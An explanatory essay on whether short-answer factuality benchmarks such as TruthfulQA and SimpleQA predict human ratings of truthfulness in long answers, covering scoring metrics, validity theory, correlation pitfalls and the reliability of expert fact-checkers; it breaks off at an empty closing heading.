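# Do Factuality Benchmark Scores Predict Human Ratings of Truthfulness in Long Answers?

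## What closed-form benchmarks and human raters each measure

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes make false statements. Researchers measure how often this happens mainly with closed-form benchmarks, which are tests of short questions that each have a fixed reference answer or a list of options, so a program can grade the answers. Checking a long-form answer, a free response of a paragraph or more, is slower because someone has to read it, look up its claims and record the errors.

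People often ask chatbots for long answers, so it matters whether closed-form benchmark scores can stand in for human ratings, which cost more to collect. We might expect raters to find fewer errors in the long answers of models that score well on short questions, since both tasks draw on what a model learned in training. But long answers also depend on which facts the model brings up, how much it writes and whether it stops when its knowledge runs out, all of which short benchmark questions fix in advance.

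Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced OpenAI's benchmark SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* and wrote that the connection between factuality in short answers and in long, fact-filled responses "remains an open research question". Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) warned in *TruthfulQA* that a good result on their benchmark does not show that a model will be equally truthful in long-form writing such as news articles.

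### Three ways to score TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a misconception or superstition. Most are one sentence long, and a typical one is "What happens if you smash a mirror?" Lin and colleagues wrote a set of true and false reference answers for each question, and three scores are based on these sets: MC1, MC2 and a score for freely generated answers.

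The two multiple-choice scores, as first designed, use the probability the model assigns to each reference answer as a continuation of the question, so the model doesn't write an answer. MC1 has one true answer and several false ones, and the model earns the point if the true answer is the most probable. MC2 has several true and several false answers, and the score is the true answers' share of the total probability.

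MC1 and MC2 scores can differ widely. In an invented example, a model assigns 25%, 20% and 15% to three true answers to the mirror question, 30% to seven years of bad luck, and 10% to another false answer. Its MC2 score is 0.60, but its MC1 score is 0 whichever true answer serves as the correct option, because bad luck is the likeliest single answer. Papers also define MC2 differently. *Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024) uses the definitions applied here, while *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) defines MC2 as the proportion of questions on which the true answers together receive more probability than the false ones, which would give the same model a score of 1 on this question.

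Many evaluators now show the model all the options and ask it to choose, which lets models use test-taking tricks. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the question. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, the reply from the benchmark's makers, introduced a version with two options per question. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the longer lists, and the makers concluded that models had not been exploiting the flaw much. This is modest evidence, because a guess is also more likely to be right when there are only two options.

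In the main task, free generation, the model writes a full sentence and a person judges it. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting a false statement, so a model that answered "No comment" to all 817 questions would score 100%. They therefore rate informativeness separately. Their best model, when prompted to hold back unless certain, was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%.

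Choosing an answer and writing one are different tasks, even when the questions are the same. In *No One Size Fits All*, Cho, Watson and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on both forms of TruthfulQA and recorded 81% accuracy when it chose from a list of options and 50% when it wrote its own answers. Guessing from the list explains some of that difference, but probably not all of it.

### SimpleQA and the price of a wrong guess

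SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, each written to have a single indisputable answer. For example, the answer to "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" is Michio Sugeno. A language model, called an LLM judge, compares each reply with the reference answer and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Wei and colleagues illustrate the grades with a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" is incorrect, because hedging does not excuse a contradiction. "I don't know" is not attempted. The grading seems solid because the researchers read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the judge on two. They estimate that around 3% of the questions are flawed.

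Later users have changed how some borderline answers are graded. Under the original rules, a reply that gives only part of the reference answer and contradicts none of it counts as not attempted. The grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026) lists incomplete answers as incorrect. If a question asks for the day, month and year, the reply "October 2018" would therefore count as not attempted under the original rules but incorrect under those in *Cortex*.

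How the grades are combined matters more. In an invented example with 100 questions, Model A answers all of them and gets 50 right and 50 wrong, while Model B gets 45 right and 15 wrong and declines 40. The table shows both models' scores on the SimpleQA metrics and then the TruthfulQA metrics, assuming that every attempted answer is informative and every refusal is uninformative.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Leader |
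|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: right answers out of all questions | 50% | 45% | A |
| Right answers out of questions attempted | 50% | 75% | B |
| F-score: harmonic mean of the two rows above | 50% | 56% | B |
| Right answers minus wrong answers | 0 | 30 | B |
| Truthful (no false statement) | 50% | 85% | B |
| Both true and informative | 50% | 45% | A |
| Share true multiplied by share informative | 50% | 51% | B |

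A has higher accuracy, but B makes 15 false statements to A's 50. The last two rows use similar measures but rank A and B differently. Lin and colleagues report the share of answers that are both true and informative. *Adaptive Activation Steering* multiplies the percentage of true answers by the percentage of informative answers, so B gets some credit for having both truthful refusals and informative errors.

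Wei and colleagues suggest making the trade-off explicit by giving one point for a right answer, zero for declining, and a penalty of p points for a wrong answer. A then scores 50 − 50p and B scores 45 − 15p, so they tie at p = 1/7. Anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than a seventh as much harm as a right answer does good should prefer B. Plain accuracy sets p to zero, so it ignores this harm and ranks A higher.

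The F-score only partly fixes the problem, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. It equals twice the number of right answers divided by the sum of the number of questions and the number of attempts, so one more guess raises it whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current score. Model B would gain by guessing on any declined question where its chance of being right was above 28%.

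Real models differ in this way. In the original SimpleQA results, GPT-4o got 38.2% of questions right and 60.8% wrong, and declined 1%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and declined 35%. Instructions can also shift this behaviour. In *SimpleQA Verified*, the research organisation Epoch AI says it tells models that wrong answers carry no penalty and that an uncertain guess is better than "I don't know". It then reports plain accuracy, whereas Google, which made this revised version of SimpleQA, computes an F-score.

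We can't tell from the quiz whether A or B would write the more accurate biography, because B may be less cautious in a long answer. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gave the same models short questions and prompts for long answers, both drawn from Wikipedia. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B declined 57% of the short questions and 9% of the long prompts; Claude 3 Sonnet went from 57% to 7%. The long prompts came from better-known pages, which must explain part of the drop. The rest may be because a cautious model writing a long answer leaves out doubtful sentences instead of refusing, and a count of refusals doesn't include those omissions.

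### How people rate a long answer

A rater can give the whole answer one verdict. For TruthfulQA's generated sentences, Lin and colleagues had evaluators choose among 13 labels with preset scores, without knowing which model had written each sentence. "Mostly true" is worth 0.9, "mixed true/false" is worth 0.1, and anything at or above 0.5 counts as true. This works tolerably for a sentence, but the verdict on a page of text depends almost entirely on where "mostly true" ends and "mixed" begins.

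The alternative is to judge each claim separately, where a claim is one checkable statement taken from the answer. Splitting an answer into claims takes some judgment. Bang and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the Japanese Empress's flag, which describes a similar but smaller chrysanthemum design on a white background, in a square shape. They extract claims about the chrysanthemum, the white background and the square shape, but leave out "smaller", so that detail won't be checked.

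Suppose someone asks who Ida Marlowe was. She is an invented bridge engineer, and the model's short biography of her yields ten claims.

| Claim | What the rater finds |
|---|---|
| 1. Marlowe came from Leeds | Supported |
| 2. She trained as a civil engineer | Supported |
| 3. She designed the Aldmoor Bridge | Supported |
| 4. She died in 1971 | Supported |
| 5. The bridge opened in 1938 | False: it opened in 1936 |
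| 6. She won a gold medal for it | False: a colleague won it |
| 7. Leeds is in Yorkshire | Supported, but beside the point |
| 8. Steel expands when it warms up | Supported, but beside the point |
| 9. Her colleagues thought her shy | No source either way |
| 10. She disliked the colour of the railings | No source either way |

Factual precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports, here six out of ten, or 60%. Raters who agree about every fact in the table can still give different scores, depending on which claims they count. A rater who excludes the two claims that nobody can check gets six out of eight, or 75%. One who excludes the irrelevant claims instead, and treats the uncheckable ones as failures, gets four out of eight, or 50%.

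Precision also does not measure omissions. If a decent short biography of Marlowe should mention eight things and this one mentions four (claims 1 to 4), its coverage is 50%. Adding ten true sentences about steel would raise precision to 80%, but coverage would stay at 50% and both errors would remain. Cutting the text to claims 1, 2 and 3 would raise precision to 100% and lower coverage to 38%. This is the same trade-off as between models A and B, with omission in place of refusal.

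Bang and colleagues guard against very short answers with recall at K, which divides the number of supported claims by a target number, 32 in their case. The three-claim version scores low on this measure, but the sentences about steel raise an answer's score because supported claims count whether or not the reader wanted them.

A list of required facts deals with padding better. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses one for questions about images. People write down the essential facts for each question, and a response counts as accurate only if it covers them and contradicts nothing. This standard is severe for long responses. One description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it got the colour and position of the artist's signature wrong.

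"Fewer errors" can mean that a smaller share of claims are false or that fewer answers contain a false claim, and these rates can differ widely. According to AIgazine, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model from late 2025, reported that about 0.8% of claims were incorrect and 5.8% of responses had at least one major error.

### Accuracy, truthfulness and honesty

Raters who check claims against sources judge factual accuracy, meaning whether the text matches the evidence. Truthfulness means avoiding false statements, so giving no answer counts as truthful. Honesty means saying what one believes, whether or not it is correct.

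In an example from Bang and colleagues, a model whose training data end in September 2023 says in late 2024 that the most recent Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. The answer is false, so it is neither accurate nor truthful. But it fits the training data, so it is honest if the model can be said to believe anything. The opposite case, an answer that is scored as truthful but is arguably not honest, can occur on TruthfulQA, where a model gets credit for "No comment" even if it would have answered correctly under a different prompt. Lin and colleagues accept this because they saw no systematic way to decide what a model "knows".

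Having a web browser does not help a rater see what a model believes. A good benchmark score does not isolate honesty either. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, written by the benchmark's creators, states that results depend on both background knowledge and what it calls a truthful orientation. It adds that if every developer trained that orientation equally well, much of the remaining difference between models would come from knowledge.

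### The two links to human ratings

Evidence on the main question is piecemeal and involves two distinct links. The benchmark-to-human link is the relationship between a closed-form score and what people find when they check long answers. The checker-to-human link is the relationship between an automatic score for long answers and those same human findings. These automatic scores often come from claim checkers, programs such as FActScore that split an answer into claims and compare each with a source.

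Comparing a benchmark score with an automatic long-form score avoids the expense of human checking, but the result applies to human ratings only as far as the automatic score agrees with them. That agreement can be weaker for longer text. Lin and colleagues trained a model, GPT-judge, to imitate their truth ratings. It matched them on 96% of answers from the largest GPT-3 under the standard prompt, but on only 80% when the prompt made GPT-3 answer in the style of a long blog post. In Cheng and colleagues' image task, human annotators confirmed 63% of the contradictions that the automatic judge reported, and the judge caught 78% of those the annotators had marked.

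In the year to late 2026, developers published both short-question factuality scores and automatic factuality scores for longer responses. Google DeepMind (2025) reports SimpleQA Verified alongside the FACTS suite. *Honesty & Hallucinations* lists SimpleQA Verified and the knowledge test AA-Omniscience among the results in Anthropic's April 2026 system card. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI advertised GPT-5.5 Instant as making fewer hallucinated claims on medical, legal and financial prompts.

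## What it takes to show that one score predicts another

Publishing a SimpleQA score and a long-form score for the same model does not show that one predicts the other. Psychologists worked on this problem long before AI researchers did, because they also want to replace slow tests with quick ones and they measure things, such as anxiety, that nobody can observe directly.

### Kinds of validity

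Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, used "criterion" to mean the outcome a tester wants to predict. To study criterion validity, a researcher gives people the test, separately measures the criterion for the same people, and computes the correlation. One of their examples is a multiple-choice spelling test that replaces taking dictation. Using SimpleQA in place of fact-checked biographies is a similar substitution, in which language models take the test and the raters' findings are the criterion.

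A test can predict a criterion it doesn't resemble. Cronbach and Meehl point out that an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a block test may predict something the employer does care about. So a benchmark of one-line answers could predict human ratings of page-long ones, but someone has to measure the correlation.

A test has content validity if its questions are a fair sample of the tasks that matter. SimpleQA has low content validity as a test of long answers because it only asks questions with one indisputable answer, which leaves out explanations of causes, summaries of conflicting evidence and most advice. TruthfulQA tests misconceptions, which are a small part of what people ask about.

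Construct validity concerns what a test measures, and it matters most when no criterion is fully adequate. Suppose a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. Cronbach and Meehl say that this number needs no further interpretation as a prediction about sweating. But anyone who calls the test a measure of anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. Similarly, the claim that SimpleQA measures truthfulness goes further than the claim that its scores correlate with rated accuracy.

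In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) added two requirements. Different methods of measuring the same property should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree better than measures of different properties do (discriminant validity). A test can therefore fail by correlating too highly with measures of a different property. In Campbell and Fiske's classic case, a 1930s test of social intelligence, three subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, no better than they correlated with subtests of general mental alertness.

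They also warned that two measures can agree because they share a method. In one study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with classmates' ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found a similar pattern when they ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. So when an LLM judge grades both the short answers and the long ones, some of the agreement between the two scores may come from the judge.

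Factuality may also be more than one property. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 models on questions about documents supplied with the prompt, and concluded that finding facts and resisting fabrication are distinct abilities. In one setup, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 had nearly the same overall accuracy, 89.3% and 89.8%, but when the documents did not contain the answer, they made one up 22.8% and 14.9% of the time.

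Human ratings are the criterion here, but raters miss errors and disagree with one another. Cronbach and Meehl note that sometimes "the criterion is no more valid than the test". If a benchmark and a group of raters disagree, the correlation can't show which is wrong. People do sometimes come to trust a measure more than its criterion. They first trusted thermometers because the readings matched what felt hot, and later trusted them over touch because the readings were repeatable and fitted physical theory. A factuality benchmark would need comparable evidence before anyone should prefer it to a careful reader with access to sources.

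### What benchmark makers check

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked at how often benchmark makers do any of this. They did a keyword search for language-model benchmarks in 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, screened the 2,189 matches with a small OpenAI model, and had 29 experts read the remaining papers. The experts reviewed 445 benchmarks.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
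|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Uses human ratings for at least some scoring | 13.0% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Presents some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Even the 53.4% includes papers whose authors only argue that their design captures what users want. Nearly half of the definitions concern properties whose meaning people dispute, such as harmlessness. The percentages are also approximate. Two experts reviewed the same paper in 46 cases, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Still, it suggests that the typical benchmark paper contains no test against a human criterion.

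### Agreement about models and agreement about claims

Two measures can rank models alike, which is called model-level agreement, even if they differ on which statements are true. *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (2021) calls model-level agreement concurrence and measures it over 20 question-answering systems in two ways. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores fit a straight line. Kendall's tau is the share of system pairs that the benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With no ties, a tau of 0.80 means that they put 90% of pairs in the same order.

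Item-level agreement means that two measures give the same verdict on the same claim. In the invented example below, a human rater and an automatic checker each mark 100 claims from three models.

| Model | Rater: supported | Checker: supported | Both: supported | Both: unsupported | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 36 | 16 | 52 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 16 | 36 | 52 |

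The checker ranks the models perfectly and gets each model's precision right because its mistakes cancel out in the totals. But within each model, its verdicts match the rater's exactly as often as they would if it assigned the same number of "supported" marks at random. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore zero for every model. Someone could use the checker to choose a model, but not to tell which sentences in an answer to distrust.

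A checker can also agree with a human rater on almost every claim and still rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose the rater finds that 80 of model X's 100 claims and 78 of model Y's 100 claims are supported. If the checker wrongly rejects three of X's claims and makes no other mistake, it agrees with the rater on 197 of the 200 claims but ranks Y first, 78 to 77.

*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) reports a related pattern in models' uncertainty on multiple-choice questions. The same benchmarks tended to produce the most uncertainty across models. But on most benchmarks, the correlation between two models' uncertainty on individual questions, averaged across all pairs of models, was close to zero. This is only an analogy, because uncertainty is not the same as error, but it shows how a benchmark average can be stable even when results on individual questions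 are not.

### How much a correlation can tell us

Most studies of this kind compare few models, so high correlations can easily arise by chance. One comparison of benchmark scores with human ratings, for example, covers just four Llama 2 models. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so two unrelated measures have a 1 in 24 chance of ranking them identically. Someone who checked 48 independent, irrelevant benchmarks against a human ranking of four models should expect about two perfect matches.

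Ten models are better but still not many. If the correlation among them is 0.8, the standard method gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.95, which is consistent with anything from a weak relationship to a nearly perfect one. (The method converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is close to normal, adds and subtracts 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of models minus three, and converts back.) With 30 models, the interval would be 0.62 to 0.90. Even that is too narrow if many of the models are variants from the same developer, because such variants are not independent.

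Noise in either measure makes a relationship look weaker than it is. A measure's reliability is roughly the correlation between two repetitions of it. The observed correlation we should expect is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose a benchmark has a reliability of 0.9, and human ratings based on a few prompts per model have a reliability of 0.6. A true correlation of 0.9 would then appear as 0.9 × √(0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.66. Automatic scores also vary between runs. Roig ran the same Qwen3 model on two servers with the same hardware and recorded fabrication rates of 24.0% and 21.6%.

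The choice of models matters as much as their number. A correlation is high when the differences between models are large compared with the scatter around the trend, so removing the weakest and strongest models lowers it. Assuming a linear relationship with even scatter, two measures that correlate at 0.8 across all models will correlate at about 0.55 among models with half the spread in benchmark scores, and at about 0.32 among models with a quarter of it. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), one benchmark's accuracy correlated at only 0.21 with a broader estimate of capability within a narrow band of ability. All five benchmarks with question-level data in that analysis were least informative about the models at the top of their range.

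This is a problem because buyers and regulators mostly compare leading models with each other. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) describes pairs of models that each got at least 171 of 180 answers right on a test and differed by one answer, which is too small a difference for any criterion to correlate with strongly.

Bang and colleagues published short-answer and long-answer scores for 13 models, and correlations calculated from those scores show several of these problems. The share of short questions answered correctly correlates at 0.58 with factual precision in long answers, with a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.86. Without GPT-4o, which did best on both, the correlation falls to 0.25. Accuracy on attempted questions alone correlates with precision at 0.60, and at 0.59 without GPT-4o. It may do better because some cautious models, such as Claude 3 Haiku, lost many points by declining short questions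 but wrote fairly precise long answers. An automatic checker produced the precision scores, so none of these correlations shows whether short-answer scores predict human ratings.

A separate study of the checker may not be enough to establish that link. For such a chain, Cronbach and Meehl concluded that one test can stand in for another only if the two correlate so highly that hardly any reliable difference remains between them. If a benchmark correlates at 0.8 with a checker, and the checker correlates at 0.8 with human raters, the correlation between the benchmark and the raters could be anywhere from 0.28 to 1. If both correlations are 0.6, it could even be negative.

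### The general-capability confound

Newer and larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so almost any two benchmarks will correlate across a wide range of models. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports a tau of 0.80 between IFEval, which tests following precise instructions, and EQ-Bench, which tests emotional understanding, although these are probably different skills.

If a factuality benchmark and human accuracy ratings each correlate at 0.8 with general capability and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A paper could present this as good evidence for the benchmark. To hold capability fixed, we subtract that product from the observed correlation and divide by √(1 − 0.8²) × √(1 − 0.8²), which is 0.36. An observed correlation of 0.64 then becomes 0. An observed correlation of 0.75 becomes about 0.31, so the benchmark would help predict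 the ratings beyond what capability predicts, but much less than 0.75 suggests.

The correlation of 0.64 is still real, and it could help someone choose between a very weak model and a very strong one, but not between two equally capable models. A maths test might have predicted the ratings just as well, so the correlation gives no reason to think that training a model to score higher on the benchmark would improve its long answers.

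Desai and colleagues found this kind of overlap in their data, where TruthfulQA is one of the knowledge benchmarks. Model rankings on knowledge benchmarks often correlated as strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks as with rankings on other knowledge benchmarks. The researchers also predicted which questions each model would get right, using either one ability score for a pair of benchmarks or a separate score for each. Separate scores improved the predictions slightly less when one benchmark tested knowledge and the other reasoning than when both tested reasoning. The researchers did not remove general ability before comparing benchmarks, so their results can't show what the benchmarks for each concept measure beyond it. They also excluded every benchmark that needs human scoring.

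Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate capability from one of its main causes, model size. Across 4,395 open models and 19 groups of reasoning questions, the average rank correlation between scores on different groups was 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but much of it remains, perhaps because models of the same size also differ in training quality.

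Kearns then built what the thesis calls a structured capabilities model, in which each benchmark score is a weighted sum of a few hidden capabilities plus an error specific to that benchmark. Each capability depends on the logarithm of the model's size plus a remainder that size doesn't explain. Scores follow an S-shaped curve because they level off near the guessing rate at the bottom and 100% at the top.

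An ordinary version, with straight lines and no size term, produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the benchmarks shared. In the structured version, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The thesis also reports a version with the S-shaped curve but no size term, and its split was almost identical, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The difference from the ordinary version therefore seems to come mostly from the curve, which casts doubt on Kearns's conclusion that the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for size.

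Kearns tested prediction by leaving out one group of questions at a time, fitting a predictive model to the lowest-scoring 80% of language models, and predicting the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, against 1.47 for an earlier method and 3.56 for size alone. The improvement over the earlier method was not statistically significant. The work used only multiple-choice questions, not long answers, but the procedure is worth copying because it tests predictions about stronger models than those used to fit the relationship.

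Controlling for capability can also remove too much. Knowing more facts is part of being more capable, and it is one of the main reasons to expect accurate long answers. If the capability index contains many knowledge questions, controlling for it removes part of what the factuality benchmark is supposed to measure. A study should therefore report the correlation with and without the control, and describe what went into the index.

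### Errors on the benchmark side

Benchmarks contain mistakes. Bang and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 405B on TruthfulQA using MC1, then let the model write full answers to see where it had gone wrong. They judged that more than 200 of the answers marked wrong under MC1, about a quarter of the test, could have been factually correct. They suggest that tone is one cause, since the model may assign more probability to a false option that sounds like its own writing than to a true option that doesn't.

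Some reference answers were also wrong, outdated or too literal. One says that there is no strong scientific evidence that kindergarten is crucial to children's development, which some studies contradict. Another says that recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country, but the question doesn't mention recreational use. Thailand also decriminalised cannabis for a time after the benchmark came out. When asked what "WIKI" stands for, Llama answered that the word comes from Hawaiian, and lost the point because the reference answer says that it doesn't stand for anything.

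Grading by comparison makes such errors hard to notice. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 decided whether an answer meant the same as the expected answer, without separately checking whether it was true. Sometimes no sensible answer can earn the point. Desai and colleagues found that the instructions for bAbI, a test of simple reasoning, called for a one-word reply, although 52 of the 1,000 questions they used asked for a two-step route such as "west north". 47 of the models scored zero on those questions.

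Random mistakes in the reference answers have a limited effect on a ranking. If 10% of the answers are wrong and no model matches the wrong ones, a model that knows 90% of the facts scores 81% and one that knows 80% scores 72%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 9, and the order stays the same. Mistakes that favour one style of answer are worse because they can reverse the order. A model that explains where a myth comes from may score lower than one that flatly denies it, although a human rater might prefer the explanation.

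Models may also have seen the test questions during training, and Bang and colleagues cite evidence that TruthfulQA is probably in many models' training data. Suppose a model would normally get half of the benchmark's 817 questions right but has memorised the answers to 100 of them. Its score rises by about six percentage points, but its long answers on other subjects become no more accurate. To avoid this, Bang and colleagues generate new questions from Wikipedia for each evaluation. This creates a smaller problem, because only about 97% of the automatically written reference answers in the sample they checked were correct.

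Guessing narrows the gap between models' scores. With two options per question, a model that can answer 40% of the questions and guesses on the rest will score about 70%, while one that can answer 60% will score about 80%. The 20-point gap between them shrinks to 10, and lucky guesses add noise to it. A model that can pick out the true option from its wording, as the decision tree for TruthfulQA did, also gets points it couldn't earn in a long answer, where there are no options to choose from.

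### An adequate study

To settle the question, a study would need at least 30 models from many developers. These would include a group of similar ability, so that the study could report the correlation within that group as well as overall. Every model would answer the same long-form prompts under the same instructions about guessing. The prompts should be things people really ask, or the result will apply only to biographies and encyclopedia topics.

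Raters would check claims against sources without knowing which model wrote them, and two raters would check some of the same claims to let the researchers estimate reliability. The researchers would report omissions and refusals as well as precision. They would decide in advance how to count claims that nobody can verify and which benchmark score to test. The choice of score matters because accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted questions can give different results, as they do for Bang and colleagues' 13 models.

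The analysis would include a general-capability index and at least one benchmark unrelated to facts, such as a maths test. If the maths test predicts the ratings as well as SimpleQA does, SimpleQA adds little. Some of the long-form prompts should call for facts that also appear in the short questions, so that the researchers can measure item-level agreement. They would also use the fitted relationship to predict error rates for models released later, because a benchmark can rank models correctly and still poorly estimate how many false claims a reader will meet.

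Most of the work is having people check the claims. Thirty models answering 50 prompts produce 1,500 answers, or 45,000 claims at 30 per answer. Checking each claim once, at two minutes per claim, would take 1,500 hours. Checking ten randomly chosen claims per answer would cut this to 500 hours and leave 500 claims per model. For a model with precision near 70%, the margin of error would then be about four percentage points either way, or more if errors cluster in particular answers. That margin is small enough to separate weak models from strong ones, but two leading models could easily differ by less.

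## How reliable human ratings of factual accuracy are

The raters in such a study would also make mistakes. A larger sample can make up for random mistakes. But if raters make more mistakes on some models' answers than on others', the ranking can be wrong, and more ratings of the same kind won't fix it.

### Rating a whole text or one clause at a time

In the past, researchers rarely asked people to check long texts. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on programs that write long summaries, typically of 150 words or more. In 73% of the papers, nobody evaluated the long summaries by hand. Of the 44 papers with human evaluation, 37 had raters judge each summary as a whole, and only 12 reported how well the raters agreed.

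Krishna and colleagues then compared two ways of rating the same 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical papers. Raters judged faithfulness, which is whether the source document supports the summary. This is easier than judging whether a chatbot's answer is true, because the rater already has the document. In the whole-summary method, three people each gave a summary a single score, out of 100 for the stories and on a five-point scale for the papers. In the finer method, the researchers split each sentence into pieces, mostly clauses, three people marked every piece as supported or not, and the score was the share of supported pieces.

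Raters agreed much more when they judged clauses. For the story summaries, the standard deviation between raters' scores for the same summary fell from 18.5 points to 6.8 on a 100-point scale, so two raters would typically differ by about 8 points instead of about 20. For the biomedical summaries, the standard deviation fell from 11.8 to 7.3, and from 11.7 to 9.3 when the researchers stopped the models from copying long phrases out of the source.

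Part of this gain is arithmetic, since an average of many yes-or-no judgments is steadier than a single rating, and a five-point scale forces large jumps. The two sets of story ratings also came from different people, because Krishna and colleagues reused whole-summary scores from an earlier project. Whatever its source, a steadier score still helps researchers compare models. Both methods put the systems in the same order. Ranking the summaries using a random half of the marked pieces also gave similar results to using all of them, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89, which supports checking only a sample of claims from each answer.

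### Experts checking claims in their own fields

Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because three raters can all miss the same error. Measuring accuracy requires claims with known answers. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) hid such claims among ordinary ones and asked experts to check them all. The claims came from deep research reports, which are long documents an AI system writes after searching the web.

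The experts were PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management, and each had published as first author in their field. Each expert wrote six research questions, received reports on them from three AI systems, and chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set contains 15 reports, which implies only five experts. The experts knew that the researchers had hidden some test claims and that full payment depended on passing.

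Of the 621 claims in the test set, 143 had known answers. The researchers made 120 of these by planting an error in a real sentence from a report. In one, they swapped the author names on two studies of antibiotic resistance in soil, and in another, they changed one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. The other 23 were narrow claims that a person had checked against the cited source. About a month after the main work, the researchers showed the experts how they had made the hidden claims, and the experts agreed with 99.3% of the intended answers.

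Working alone, the experts labelled 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%), although they mostly reported high confidence. Someone who marked every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%, since 120 of the claims contained planted errors. The experts' main problem was accepting false claims. They missed between 33 and 56 of the 120 planted errors (28% to 47%), depending on how many of the 23 true claims they labelled correctly.

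These claims were much harder than the ones raters usually see. Huang and colleagues favoured claims that were central to a report's argument and claims that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. A sentence counted as unsupported if any part of it was, and the experts had to compare it with the research literature as a whole, because a cited source can be outdated or disputed. In a pilot, a single difficult claim could take hours. The project took more than 400 hours for 944 claims, or over 25 minutes each, compared with the two minutes assumed in the cost estimate above. Raters should do far better than 60.8% on facts they can simply look up, such as when Ida Marlowe's bridge opened.

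Adding a second expert may not improve the ratings much. In the pilot, people slowed down and made more errors on topics only slightly outside their specialty, as when a researcher who trained language models by reinforcement learning checked a report about document retrieval. Second raters often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without necessarily improving accuracy.

Huang and colleagues got more accurate labels when they showed the experts an AI checker's labels and reasons. In three further rounds, the checker labelled the same claims, and when its label differed from the current one, the expert decided whether to change the current label. The checker improved from round to round, but the experts didn't know how accurate it was. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after the first of these rounds, about 85% after the second and 90.9% after the third.

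The experts switched to the checker's answer much more often when it was right than when it was wrong. In the first round, the expert was wrong and the checker right on 28% of the hidden claims, and the expert switched to the right answer on four-fifths of these. The expert was right and the checker wrong on another 16%, and the expert switched to the wrong answer on about a sixth of these. Both were wrong on a further 11%, and nobody corrected any of them. This is the method's weak point, because an error that the expert and the checker share causes no dispute and stays uncorrected until there is a better checker.

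The experiment also had no comparison group that rechecked the claims without an AI checker, so some of the improvement may come from taking a second look. The final labels are partly the checker's work, so another checker of the same design might agree with them because it makes the same mistakes. Huang and colleagues recognise this risk and plan new expert reviews once automatic updates have changed more than 5% of the labels.

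Experts' labels can be wrong on more ordinary questions too. Huang and colleagues took 200 sentences from ExpertQA, a collection of model answers to questions that experts had written, choosing only sentences that the original raters had called definitely correct or definitely incorrect. Their checker disagreed with 90 of these labels. Fourteen of the disputed sentences made no checkable claim. The researchers gave 30 of the others to new experts, who didn't know either verdict but could use language models as well as search engines. These experts sided with the checker 28 times, though the language models may have led them to repeat some of its mistakes. In one case, the original rater had accepted the claim that an in-memory database doesn't save data to disk, although many do.

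### What rater error does to a precision score

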